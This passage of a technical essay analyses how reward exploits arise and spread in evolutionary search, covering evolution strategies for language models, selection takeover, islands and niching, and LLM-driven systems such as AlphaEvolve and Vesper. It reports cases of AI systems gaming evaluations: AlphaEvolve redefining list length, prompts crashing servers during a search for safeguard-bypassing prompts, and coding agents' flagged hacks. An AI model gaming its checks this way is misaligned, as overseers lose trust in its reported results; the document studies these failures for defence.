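A loophole can also look narrow only because the search is still far from it. Suppose the exploit works everywhere beyond a line that is 3.09 standard deviations of the noise from θ. About 1 in 1,000 perturbations cross the line, so the exploit again adds 0.1 to the average. After θ moves one standard deviation closer, about 18 in 1,000 cross it and the exploit adds 1.8. The average therefore rises as θ approaches the line, and the search can follow that slope. An isolated pocket that at most 1 in 1,000 perturbations hit, even from the best position of θ, never adds more than 0.1.

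The number of copies, N, has a different role here from population size in the earlier models. A larger N improves the estimate of the average but doesn't change the objective. With N = 30, at least one copy hits the 1-in-1,000 exploit in about 3% of steps. If the other 29 copies all score the same, the exploit's normalised score is √29, or about 5.4, whether the exploit earns 100 points or a million. With the settings that Qiu and colleagues used on an arithmetic task (σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005), θ moves about 9% of the way towards that copy. One hit doesn't move the search into the loophole, but repeated hits in the same direction could.

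Earlier work on evolution strategies used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million parameters, so it was surprising that a population of 30 was enough for models with billions. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* also reports that larger language models need smaller populations.

Cho and Han argue that even 30 aren't necessary. They perturbed the model in opposite pairs and rewarded it only for right answers. With two pairs, training collapsed when they normalised the scores, because normalisation turns even a tiny difference between two numbers into the same fixed gap. Without normalisation, two pairs were enough to improve models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on two tasks, while a model of half a billion parameters improved on only one. They didn't measure exploitation, but their result suggests that a very small normalised population can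 follow chance differences instead of the average.

### Do evolution strategies resist exploits?

Qiu and colleagues argue that smoothing makes evolution strategies harder to fool, since an exploit usually doesn't have other high-scoring solutions all around it. Their main evidence is an experiment in which they trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to give short answers. The reward was

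−|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

The formula doesn't check whether the answer is right. For "Solve: 3 + 5 =", the reply "%" earns the same perfect score as "8". The training set contained only this question and one about whether penguins can fly. Qiu and colleagues trained the model with evolution strategies and with GRPO, both with 30 answers per question at each step. They ran each setting four times for 1,000 steps and tested the resulting models on eight other questions.

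GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when the penalty for drifting from the original model was weak or absent. A stronger penalty prevented this. Evolution strategies produced no exploits even without such a penalty. The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and their spread across runs.

| Method | Drift penalty | Reward | Drift from the original model | Exploits seen |
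|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 | In some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 | None |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 | None |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.001 | None | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 | None |
| Evolution strategies, σ = 0.0015 | None | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 | None |

The averages leave out the GRPO models that exploited the reward, and Qiu and colleagues don't report how many there were. The two evolution-strategy settings in the table cover only eight runs. If evolution strategies exploited this reward in a quarter of all runs, eight runs would still show no exploits about 10% of the time. If they exploited it in a tenth of runs, that would happen about 43% of the time. Qiu and colleagues call evolution strategies inherently less susceptible to reward hacking, but one loophole and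 two training questions are too little evidence for that conclusion.

Smoothing may not explain the difference either. GRPO chooses each word or symbol partly at random, so it occasionally produces a meaningless symbol that earns the reward. In the evolution-strategy runs, each perturbed model always gave its most likely answer, so a meaningless symbol could appear only if the noise had made it the most likely output. The exploit may therefore have been less accessible, which would fit the findings of Lyu and colleagues without invoking smoothing. Qiu and colleagues mention this difference in sampling and present smoothing as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence. Repeating the training at several noise scales would test whether exploits become more common as the noise shrinks.

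In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, studied the variety of correct answers that models give. Among models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, those trained with evolution strategies solved more problems than those trained with reinforcement learning when each model had many attempts. Reinforcement learning had narrowed the range of answers. This fits the idea that evolution strategies settle in broad regions, but it doesn't show that those regions are free of exploits. A model that keeps a wider range of answers may also be able to find more loopholes.

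Lehman and colleagues report that a team at the University of Freiburg used a simple evolution strategy to play the Atari game Q\*bert, and it found two exploitable bugs. In the first, the player lures an enemy into jumping off the platform with it and collects points for the kill, but the game doesn't deduct a life, so the player can repeat the trick indefinitely. In the second, a particular sequence of moves completes the first level without starting the next. The platforms blink and the score rises rapidly while the player moves around, seemingly at random. The second bug raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, hadn't known about it.

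The second bug looks narrow because triggering it takes a specific sequence of moves. After that, however, almost any movement seems to score. Nobody measured how many perturbations of the winning network still triggered the bug, so we don't know whether the loophole was broad in the sense that matters for smoothing. The case still shows that evolution strategies offer no general protection against loopholes.

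Krcah's motionless tower is probably a broad loophole, since most small changes to a tall creature leave it tall. Averaging over perturbations would do little to remove it, and could even favour the tower over a real jumper whose legs need precise timing. Averaging would also favour Watson and Ficici's spinning robots over the delicately balanced textbook design.

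## How a discovered loophole spreads through a population

The first exploit in a run appears in a single candidate among hundreds or thousands. It may disappear in the next generation, or the candidate's descendants may fill the population within a few generations. The outcome depends mostly on how the algorithm chooses parents.

### Tournament, rank and proportionate selection

In tournament selection, the algorithm draws s candidates at random, makes the highest scorer a parent, and repeats until it has filled the next generation. An exploit with the top score wins every tournament it enters. A population of n requires n tournaments, and each candidate enters s of them on average, so the exploit averages s copies in the next generation. Larger tournaments therefore create stronger selection pressure.

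Rank selection sorts the population by score and bases each candidate's average number of copies only on its rank. In the strongest linear version, the best candidate averages two copies, the middle one averages one and the worst gets none. Fitness-proportionate selection uses the scores themselves, so a candidate with three times the average score averages three copies.

Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (1991), worked out how quickly the best candidate spreads under each scheme. A tournament picks a parent without the exploit only if all s entrants lack it. If a share Q of the population lacks the exploit, the expected share in the next generation is therefore Q^s. Starting from one exploit, and stopping when only one candidate still lacks it, the takeover time is approximately

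(ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

For n = 1,000, the numerator is 6.91 + 1.93 = 8.84, so takeover takes about 13 generations with tournaments of two and about 5.5 with tournaments of five. The strongest version of linear ranking gives the same expected growth as tournaments of two.

Under proportionate selection, the result depends on how much more the exploit scores. If it scores r times as much as each of its n − 1 rivals, its expected share after t generations is

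r^t / (r^t + n − 1)

An exploit that scores 100 times as much as each of its 999 rivals should make up 100/1,099, or about 9%, of the next generation and 10,000/10,999, or about 91%, of the one after. The table shows the expected number of copies in a population of 1,000.

| Generation | Tournaments of two | Tournaments of five | Proportionate, 100 times the score | Proportionate, 10% higher score |
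|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 91 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 909 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 118 | 999 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 956 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 10 | 641 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 13 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 |

Under proportionate selection, an exploit that scores 10% higher than its rivals needs about 145 generations to take over the population. Proportionate selection is faster than tournaments of two only if the exploit scores at least about three times as much as its rivals. Takeover can be even slower when scores are spread out, because the best candidate then barely beats the runner-up. For 1,000 scores spread evenly between zero and one, Goldberg and Deb's formula gives about 6,900 generations.

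Under proportionate selection, takeover time also depends on where the fitness scale starts. An exploit that scores 60 when everyone else scores 6 takes over in about six generations. If the designer adds 100 points to every score, the scores become 160 and 106, and takeover takes about 34 generations.

Tournament and rank selection use only the order of the scores, so an exploit that beats its rivals by 1% spreads just as fast as one that beats them a millionfold. The larger jump in score may alert the designer, however. Under tournaments of two, the exploit makes up only about 3% of the population after five generations. A designer who inspects the top scorer in each generation can see it at once, while one who inspects 20 random candidates in the fifth generation would miss it about half the time.

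### Losing an exploit by chance

These growth curves are averages, and a single candidate can easily do worse than average. Under tournaments of two, the number of copies of a new exploit roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of two. It therefore has a probability of e^−2, or 13.5%, of leaving no copies at all. Even if it leaves some, they may all fail to reproduce later. If q is the chance that its whole line eventually dies out, then

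q = e^(2(q − 1))

which gives q ≈ 20%. With tournaments of five, the chance of loss is only about 0.7%. With proportionate selection and a score 10% above the rest, it is about 82%, so most modest exploits disappear before they have spread at all.

Mutation and crossover can make loss more likely by breaking copies of the exploit. If they break a fifth of the copies, the average number of working copies falls from two to 1.6, and the chance of loss rises from 20% to about 36%. If they break half, the average falls to one and the exploit can't reliably spread. With tournaments of five, the exploit can still spread as long as fewer than 80% of its copies break. Strong selection pressure therefore allows exploits to spread even if their copies often break, and it speeds the spread of those whose copies rarely do.

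These losses matter less when the search finds the exploit often. If it produces a new example every five generations, a 20% chance of losing each one delays the takeover by just over a generation on average. If it finds the exploit only once, the run has a 20% chance of losing it permanently.

Many algorithms prevent such losses through elitism, which copies one or more of the best candidates unchanged into the next generation. An exploit with the top score therefore stays in the population until something outscores it, and it has a new chance to spread in every generation. For a rare exploit under tournaments of two, elitism raises the chance of an eventual takeover from about 80% to nearly 100%. If an honest solution has the top score, elitism protects that solution until an exploit outscores it, and doesn't protect exploits that score slightly lower.

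Which candidate the algorithm removes can have a similar effect. In *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules* (2000), Rudolph studied algorithms that replace one candidate at a time. One rule draws two candidates and copies the better one over a randomly chosen member of the population. That member may be the only copy of the best candidate, and Rudolph proved that the rule loses the best candidate in almost half of all runs. An algorithm that instead copies the better of the two over the worse never loses the best candidate.

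Rudolph recommends rules that keep the best candidate but spread it slowly, so that the search can test more alternatives in the meantime. If the best candidate is an exploit, such a rule guarantees that it survives but delays its takeover of the population.

### What premature convergence locks in

Premature convergence is the loss of variety before a search has found the best available solutions. After a takeover, nearly every parent carries the same design, and the search mostly tests small changes to it. Goldberg and Deb point out that takeover time is a rough estimate of how long a genetic algorithm can run before mutation becomes its main way to explore.

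Goldberg and Deb use the idea to explain the behaviour of Genitor, an algorithm that breeds one candidate at a time and always removes the worst. In the time Genitor takes to produce as many offspring as the population holds, the number of copies of the best candidate can grow by a factor of about 7.4, compared with 2 under tournaments of two. For a population of 1,000, their formula gives a takeover time of about 3.5 generations. They suggest that this speed causes premature convergence, which would explain why Genitor's designer turned to large populations and to several separate ones.

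A population that converges quickly can get stuck on an early exploit. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) describes GenProg's attempt to repair a web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data. The five tests of normal behaviour didn't check POST requests, so GenProg removed the feature. With a sixth test, it produced a good repair. Without that test, a population that had converged on the deletion would have been under no selection pressure to restore the missing code, since its score was already perfect.

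Convergence can also trap the population at a mediocre but legitimate solution before the search finds a higher-scoring exploit. The loss of variety then reduces gaming, but the result is poor.

In both cases, a faster takeover leaves fewer chances to find a better design. In a hypothetical population of 1,000, one candidate has a new design with the highest score so far. A design that scores even higher can arise only outside that candidate's line, where each new candidate has a 1 in 5,000 chance of having it. With tournaments of two, about 8,600 candidates are born outside the line during the takeover, and the chance that at least one has the better design is 82%. With tournaments of five, only about 3,400 are born outside it, and the chance falls to 50%.

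Slower takeover helps the intended solution if that solution scores higher than the exploit that is spreading. If the exploit scores higher, the extra time mainly makes the search more likely to find the exploit.

The effect of slowing a takeover therefore depends heavily on whether the score has a ceiling. GenProg's score can't exceed the number of tests, so a genuine repair can at least tie with an exploit, and a slower takeover gives the repair time to appear. In some simulators and games, a bug can raise the score without limit, and no genuine solution can compete for long. Slowing the takeover is then more likely to increase gaming by the end of the run, although it also gives the designer longer to notice.

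### Islands and grids

Restricting which candidates compete with each other is one way to slow takeover. An island model divides the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best members. A grid, or cellular, model gives each candidate a fixed position and lets it compete only with its neighbours. *From Cells to Islands* (2008) gives the usual reason for slowing selection this way, which is to avoid converging too fast on a local optimum, a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

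With tournaments of two, an exploit takes over an undivided population of 1,000 in about 13 generations. If the designer splits the population into ten islands of 100, the exploit takes over its own island in about nine generations, but can reach the others only by migration. If the islands form a ring and each sends its best member to the next one every 20 generations, the exploit needs nine migrations to reach them all, or roughly 180 generations. This assumes that no island loses the exploit by chance after it arrives.

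For most of that time, several islands have no exploit. A designer comparing them may notice that the best score has jumped on one island and barely moved on the others. A real breakthrough can produce the same pattern, so it justifies inspecting the winner but doesn't prove cheating. Like separate small runs, islands can also keep a slower route to an exploit open, and migration will later spread that exploit if it scores higher.

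On a grid, an exploit can spread only from the edge of the patch it already occupies. Simoncini, Verel and colleagues (2006) measured this effect in *Anisotropic Selection in Cellular Genetic Algorithms*, using 4,096 candidates on grids whose opposite edges join and averaging over 1,000 runs per grid. At each step, the program drew two candidates from a cell and its four neighbours, and the better one replaced the cell's occupant if it scored higher.

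| Grid | Takeover time in generations |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 83 |
| 32 × 128 | 118 |
| 16 × 256 | 225 |
| 8 × 512 | 450 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 937 |
| 2 × 2,048 | 2,101 |

Goldberg and Deb's formula gives about 15 generations for an undivided population of this size. The comparison isn't exact, because the grid rule never replaces a better candidate with a worse one and so can't lose the exploit by chance. On the narrowest grid, the exploit soon spans the short side and can then advance only at two fronts, each two cells wide.

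*Centric selection* (2011) summarises models that follow the same logic. The number of copies grows in proportion to time when the population forms a ring, and in proportion to the square of time when it forms a two-dimensional grid. For a population divided into islands, one model adds up a separate S-shaped growth curve for each island.

Simoncini and colleagues also slowed takeover on a square grid by drawing competitors more often from above and below than from the sides. They placed two different candidates with equal top scores on the grid. Under ordinary selection, the two had mixed across the whole grid after 1,000 generations. With a strong enough vertical preference, they occupied separate regions with stable borders. An exploit and an honest solution with equal scores could coexist in this way. Niching methods such as fitness sharing also aim for coexistence, but they use the similarity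 between candidates instead of their positions.

Slowing the spread too much can hurt even the fitness score. Simoncini and colleagues tested the vertical preference on a problem of assigning 30 facilities to 30 locations, with 400 candidates and 500 runs per setting. On a scale from 0 (no preference) to 1 (no sideways competition at all), average results improved up to 0.86 and then got worse. They didn't study exploits, but the result suggests that extreme isolation can also stop a population from using what it has found.

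### A perfect score for every peer

In all of these models, an exploit spreads by inheritance. GenProg also produced a case in which a loophole benefited candidates that had not inherited the exploit. Lehman and colleagues report that the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted the files when it ran. Because of how the researchers had written the test function, the missing files gave a perfect score to that program and all of its peers.

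Weimer's slides summarise the repair as deleting the trusted output and printing nothing. Neither account gives the population size or the number of generations before anyone noticed.

Takeover time does not apply here because the deletion changed the conditions of the test. Every candidate tested after the deletion gains the advantage at once, but only one carries the code responsible. If the files stay missing, all later candidates tie, and selection among them is random. In a population of 1,000 tied candidates, the descendants of the program that deleted the files have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of eventually taking over. Most likely, the code that deleted the files would disappear while the perfect scores remained, and someone who examined only the final programs would not find the cause.

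Running each candidate with its own fresh copy of the files would prevent this spillover but leave the loophole open. The program that deletes its copy would still get a perfect score, and the exploit could then spread by inheritance. To close the loophole, the test function has to treat a missing file as a failure.

According to Weimer, some of GenProg's programs also used so much memory that the operating system began to kill GenProg itself at random, and others sent developers so many emails that Amazon's cloud service warned the team about spam. Weimer suggests checking in advance whether a program that is empty, never finishes or always crashes would pass a test. Despite these problems, GenProg showed that a computer could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs, according to Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*.

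### When a language model writes the mutations

Recent systems evolve programs by using a language model to rewrite them instead of mutating them at random. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, shows the model some of the highest-scoring programs so far, prompts it for an improvement and scores the result automatically. An exploit can then spread when the model edits a program that contains it, or when the model copies it from an example into another program.

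In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The researchers describe exploiting the evaluation function, which they call reward hacking, as a frequent failure pattern. AlphaEvolve can't edit that function, but one participant found that it had created a new type of list with its own definition of length, so any evaluator that checked the length would get a false number. Another participant reported that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

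Before each run, a second AI agent checked the setup for known kinds of loophole. Bäuerle and colleagues consider this check valuable, but they had no comparison without the agent, and exploits still commonly emerged during the runs. They report the total number of experiments, which the anecdote collections lack, but not how many had exploits. Participants usually started with short runs, looked at the results, corrected the setup and started again. Restarting from the original program discards the whole population, including every descendant of an exploit.

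A search can also spread a design that scored well by luck. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. One run generated and scored about 2,500 designs and closed about half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible probe. But Kramár and colleagues believe the large early improvement in the score AlphaEvolve used for selection came from random variation in training, and performance on separate test data improved less than that score did.

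Selection from many noisy scores should produce this result. If 2,500 designs were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the highest scorer would be about 3.5 standard deviations above the average. Its offspring wouldn't inherit the luck, but a system that never scored it again would keep using it as a parent. Kramár and colleagues reduced the problem by training each design several times with different random starting values. Averaging four results, for example, would halve the noise.

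Their clearest exploit came from a different use of AlphaEvolve, a search for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The score counted a missing response as a success, so in early runs AlphaEvolve sometimes made the prompts long enough to crash the servers running the model. Counting missing responses as failures reduced the problem. A crash could also have earned credit for other prompts waiting on the same server, much as the GenProg deletion did for other candidates, though Kramár and colleagues don't report that this happened.

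### Removing exploits from the parent pool

A designer can also try to stop an exploit from spreading after it appears. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system in which AI coding agents improve programs over many rounds. A separate agent inspects each scored program, and any program it flags as a hack cannot become a parent.

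The task was to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlap, to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best human result was 2.634. Ishibashi and colleagues tested a stronger model (GPT-5.2-Codex) and a weaker one (GPT-5.1-Codex-mini), with and without a shared history of earlier attempts that the agents could search. They ran each version twice with a budget of 40 million tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

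| Model | Shared history | Programs flagged as hacks | Best valid score with detection | Best valid score without detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| Weaker | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| Weaker | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Without detection, the stronger model's top raw score was above 10 billion, an obvious exploit. To find the best valid score in those runs, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded everything above 3. They write that detection improved the stronger model's results, but the best valid scores were no better with it. With the weaker model, detection made results worse, probably because it used tokens that could have generated more candidates.

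The undetected exploits did surprisingly little damage to the honest search. Vesper has five islands, each with at most five programs, and takes 70% of parents from the top fifth by score. If it applies this rule to each island separately, the top fifth is a single program, and an exploit ranked first would be the parent of most new programs on its island. Every 50 programs, the islands copy their best to their neighbours, so an exploit could reach all five in two migrations if copies travel both ways round the ring. The runs without detection produced 452 and 742 programs on average, enough for at least nine migrations. The best honest packing may have appeared before the exploits spread, or the model may have written honest programs even when the parent was a hack. Discarding scores above 3 would also miss any exploit with a plausible score.

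Barring flagged programs from becoming parents stops them from passing on their code, but it doesn't make the loophole harder to find. Even with detection, and without the shared history, about one in 13 of the stronger model's programs was a hack. Some may have descended from hacks that the detector missed, but a capable model can also produce a new hack from a parent that isn't one.

The higher rate with the shared history might mean that agents got ideas for hacks from records of other attempts, including those on other islands, which would be another way for hacks to spread without inheritance. But Vesper is supposed to store only programs that pass inspection, so the ideas would have had to come from undetected hacks or from notes. Two runs per version are also too few to rule out chance. The zeros for the weaker model are also uncertain, because the same model was used as the detector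 and may have missed some of its own hacks.

A detector can stop an exploit from spreading by inheritance even if it misses some copies. To bring the average number of offspring per copy below one, it has to catch more than half of the copies under tournaments of two and more than 80% under tournaments of five. These thresholds assume that the detector misses copies independently. In practice, if it misses one version of an exploit, it will probably miss its near-identical offspring too, so selection would favour the exploits that the detector can't recognise.

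## Fitness sharing, crowding and speciation

Grids and islands slow an exploit by limiting where it can spread. Niching methods instead make similar candidates compete mainly with each other, so several kinds can survive in one population. If the method treats intended solutions and exploits as different kinds, the intended solutions may survive even when the exploits score far higher.

Krcah's somersaulters scored nearly ten times as much as real jumpers. Suppose, similarly, that a population of 110 contains two designs, a real jumper that scores 10 and a somersaulter that scores 100. Under tournament or proportionate selection, the real jumpers would usually be gone about ten generations after the somersaulters began to spread.

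### Fitness sharing

Fitness sharing divides each candidate's score by the number of candidates similar to it. John Holland introduced the idea and Goldberg and Richardson improved it in 1987, according to Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*. For a population of N, the formula is

shared score of i = score of i / [sh(i,1) + sh(i,2) + … + sh(i,N)]

where sh(i,j) measures how similar candidates i and j are:

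sh(i,j) = 1 − (d/σ)^α if d is less than σ, and 0 otherwise

Here d is the distance between the two candidates, σ is the distance beyond which they no longer share fitness, and α is usually 1. Identical candidates have a similarity of 1, so each of 20 identical copies keeps a twentieth of its score. The algorithm then picks parents in proportion to their shared scores.

In the example, suppose all copies of a design are identical and the two designs are more than σ apart. If there are h honest jumpers, each has a shared score of 10/h, which adds up to 10 whatever h is. The somersaulters' shared scores add up to 100. The expected number of honest jumpers in the next generation is therefore

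110 × 10/(10 + 100) = 10

This holds whether the current generation has one honest jumper or 109. A single somersaulter among 109 honest jumpers will produce 100 copies in the next generation on average, compared with about nine under ordinary proportionate selection. Sharing therefore speeds up the exploit's initial spread but then keeps it from filling the last ten places.

How many places remain depends on the ratio of the scores.

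| Exploit's score | Expected honest candidates | Chance that none survive the next generation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 90% |

Keeping ten honest jumpers alongside an exploit that scores 10,000 would take a population of 10,010. If a bug lets the score rise indefinitely, as one did in Q\*bert, any fixed population eventually becomes too small to keep them.

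The result also depends on the scale of the scores, as it does under ordinary proportionate selection. Some designers raise scores to a power before sharing to make the peaks stand out from their surroundings. Squaring the scores of 10 and 100 cuts the honest group from ten members to about one. Sareni and Krähenbühl warn that too high a power lets "super-individuals" dominate and the population converge early. Adding 100 points to every score instead raises the honest group to 39.

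Chance also matters, because ten is only an average. Sareni and Krähenbühl compared three ways of picking parents by shared score, averaging ten runs for each. Stochastic universal selection, which keeps each candidate's number of copies as close as possible to the expected number, did best. Tournament selection didn't form stable groups. But even the best method has to round an expected 0.11 copies to zero or one, and it would round to zero 89% of the time.

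### Competing with a parent or a neighbour

Crowding changes which candidate a newcomer can replace. In Kenneth De Jong's original version, a child replaced the most similar member of a small random sample. The sample often contained nothing very similar, so children frequently replaced members of other groups. Mahfoud (1995), in *Niching methods for genetic algorithms*, improved on this with deterministic crowding, which works as follows:

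1. Take two parents, cross them and mutate the results to produce two children.
2. Match each child with one parent, choosing the pairing that puts the closest candidates together.
3. Replace a parent if its matched child scores higher.

Without crossover, each parent has one child and competes only with that child, so a population of 110 is 110 separate lineages. The algorithm never compares an honest jumper with a somersaulter in another lineage, however much higher the somersaulter scores. When the first somersaulter appears, it replaces only its parent.

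Honest lineages can still disappear one at a time. If an honest jumper has a 1 in 1,000 chance per generation of producing a somersaulting child that replaces it, half of the honest lineages will be gone after about 690 generations. Each change is permanent because an honest child of a somersaulter would score lower than its parent. The 690 figure depends on how easy the exploit is to find, not on how well it scores. Crossing an honest jumper with a somersaulter can also move a lineage from one design to the other. *Crossover Interactions Among Niches* examines how such crosses change the sizes of the groups.

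Some variants give up part of this protection. In probabilistic crowding, the child and parent each win with a probability proportional to their scores, so the ratio of the scores matters again. In restricted tournament selection, the child competes with the closest of w randomly drawn members. This resembles De Jong's version, except that the child replaces that member only if it scores higher. With w = 5 and one somersaulter among 110, a somersaulting child has about a 95% chance of drawing only honest jumpers and replacing one of them. With equal numbers of both designs, that chance is about 3%. The exploit therefore spreads quickly at first and then much more slowly.

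### Clearing

*A clearing procedure as a niching method for genetic algorithms* (1996) proposed giving all of a group's resources to its best members instead of dividing them evenly among all of them. The algorithm sorts the population by score and declares the best candidate a winner. It lets the winner and up to κ − 1 other candidates within a distance σ of it keep their scores, and sets the scores of the rest within that distance to zero. It then repeats this with the best remaining candidate.

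With κ = 1, the example has one honest winner with a score of 10, one somersaulting winner with a score of 100, and 108 candidates with a score of zero. If the algorithm always removes a candidate with the lowest cleared score, the honest winner survives at any ratio between the two winning scores, but the ratio can still affect how many offspring it has. If the algorithm picks parents in proportion to cleared scores, the honest winner averages ten offspring against an exploit that scores 100, but only 0.11 against one that scores 10,000. In the second case, the honest design would survive but hardly improve. Picking parents at random, regardless of score, avoids this problem.

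### Speciation in NEAT

NEAT, short for NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies, evolves the connections of a neural network and their strengths. It starts with very small networks and adds parts by mutation. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, noticed that a new part usually lowers the score at first because its connection strengths are random or poorly adjusted. They used speciation to give these larger networks time to improve.

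NEAT numbers each new connection when it first appears, which makes it possible to line up two genomes and measure the distance between them:

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

E is the number of connections in one genome that are newer than any in the other, and D is the number of other connections that only one of them has. W is the average difference in strength between the connections they share. N is the number of genes in the larger genome, though the program can use N = 1 when both genomes have fewer than 20. In most of their experiments, Stanley and Miikkulainen set c₁ and c₂ to 1 and c₃ to 0.4, with a threshold of 3. For two small networks with N = 1, E = 2, D = 1 and W = 0.5, δ is 2 + 1 + 0.2 = 3.2, so they belong to different species.

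In each generation, the program compares every network with one representative of each existing species and puts it in the first species that is close enough. If no species is close enough, the program starts a new one with that network. It then divides each network's score by the size of its species and gives each species offspring in proportion to the sum of its members' divided scores. That sum equals the species' average score, so species that average 10 and 100 again get 10 and 100 offspring out of 110.

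Two further rules make NEAT less likely than plain sharing to preserve an honest solution. The lowest scorers in each species don't breed, and if a species' best score hasn't improved for 15 generations, none of its members breed. Because offspring replace the whole population, the species then dies out. An honest jumper that has reached its physical limit would disappear this way, while an exploit with no ceiling could survive by continuing to improve.

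Stanley and Miikkulainen tested speciation on a task in which a network balances two poles on a moving cart.

| Version | Average evaluations when successful | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0 of 120 |
| Speciation, but random starting networks | 23,033 | 1 of 20 |
| No speciation, random starting networks | 25,600 | 5 of 20 |

Stanley and Miikkulainen emphasise that NEAT was seven times slower without speciation. But that version also started with random networks, and the middle row suggests that the random start caused most of the slowdown. The remaining difference is five failures against one, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. They had a good reason for the random start, since without speciation new parts would die out and the networks would never grow. Speciation may help mostly by letting networks start small, a benefit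 this comparison can't measure.

Their picture of a typical run shows the protection more directly. The winning species had only 38 of the 150 networks at the end, and most species that had fallen well behind were still alive.

### TwoMax: proofs for two equal peaks

Mathematicians have studied most of these methods on a problem called TwoMax. Each candidate is a string of n bits, and its score is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger. The two peaks, all ones and all zeros, are as far apart as two strings can be. The task is to have both in the population. A designer would want this if one peak were the intended solution and the other an exploit with the same score.

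Friedrich, Oliveto, Sudholt and Witt compared several methods on a version of this problem in 2009. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) surveys their results and later ones, and *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (Covantes Osuna and Sudholt, 2022) adds restricted tournaments. All use the same basic algorithm, which keeps μ strings of n bits, picks one at random, flips each bit with probability 1/n, and lets the result replace a string with the lowest score if it scores at least as well. The table gives the chance of finding both peaks in a time proportional to μ × n × log n, which for ten strings of 100 bits is a few thousand evaluations times a constant.

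| Method | Chance of finding both peaks | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| No niching | Close to 0 | μ well below n/log n |
| No duplicate strings | Close to 0 | μ well below √n |
| No duplicate scores | Close to 0 | Any practical μ |
| Probabilistic crowding | Practically 0 | Any μ |
| Deterministic crowding | At least 1 − 1/2^(μ−1) | Any practical μ |
| Fitness sharing | Certain, in expected time | μ at least 3 |
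| Clearing | Certain, in expected time | μ at least κn²/4 |
| Restricted tournament | High | w at least 2.5 × μ × ln n |

Chances "close to 0" approach zero as the strings get longer. The sharing and clearing results use σ = n/2.

Without niching, copies of the first string to reach a peak usually fill the population before any other string reaches the opposite peak. After that, reaching the opposite peak requires a mutation that flips every bit at once, which has a probability of 1 in 10^200 for a 100-bit string.

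Banning duplicate strings hardly helps, because the string at a peak has many near-copies. A string of 100 zeros has 100 variants with one zero changed to a 1, and each scores 99. These variants can fill the population just as exact copies would.

Banning duplicate scores fails because a new string replaces any existing string with the same score, even one on the opposite side. Once the population has reached one peak, almost any mutation to a string near it produces slightly worse offspring. These offspring replace strings with the same scores on the other side, which are still climbing and depend on much rarer improvements. An honest solution and an exploit with equal scores couldn't coexist under this rule.

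Probabilistic crowding barely improves fitness. A string that scores 61 beats one that scores 60 only 50.4% of the time, so helpful and harmful mutations survive almost equally often. Even with exponential time, it gets no significantly closer to either peak than random search.

Deterministic crowding succeeds because its μ lineages are independent and each is equally likely to climb either peak. In a population of ten, the other nine lineages all end up on the same peak as the first with probability 1/2⁹, so the population reaches both peaks 99.8% of the time.

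Fitness sharing needs at least three strings. With two, it often gets stuck if both start on the same side or if one starts with a much higher score. With three or more, a group near one peak lowers its own shared scores so much that the string furthest from the peak gains an advantage by moving back down the slope, and it eventually climbs the other side. This works less well when many offspring appear at once. If two strings have two offspring per generation, a group can grow so large that its shared scores collapse and it disappears, and the algorithm will almost certainly end up with both strings on one peak.

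Clearing instead reaches the second peak through strings that have lost their scores. These are under no selection pressure to stay near the winner, so they drift at random until one is far enough away to start a new group. The proof requires 2,500 strings for 100 bits with κ = 1, though fewer may be enough. Sudholt notes that clearing also works when the two slopes differ, while the analysis of fitness sharing is sensitive to the actual scores.

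In the experiments in *Investigating the effects Diversity Mechanisms have on Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic Environments* (2016), only clearing, crowding and fitness sharing found both peaks of a two-peak problem, while an island model and two simpler methods did not. The three successful methods did worse than the others on a problem with a single peak, where maintaining diversity only slows the search.

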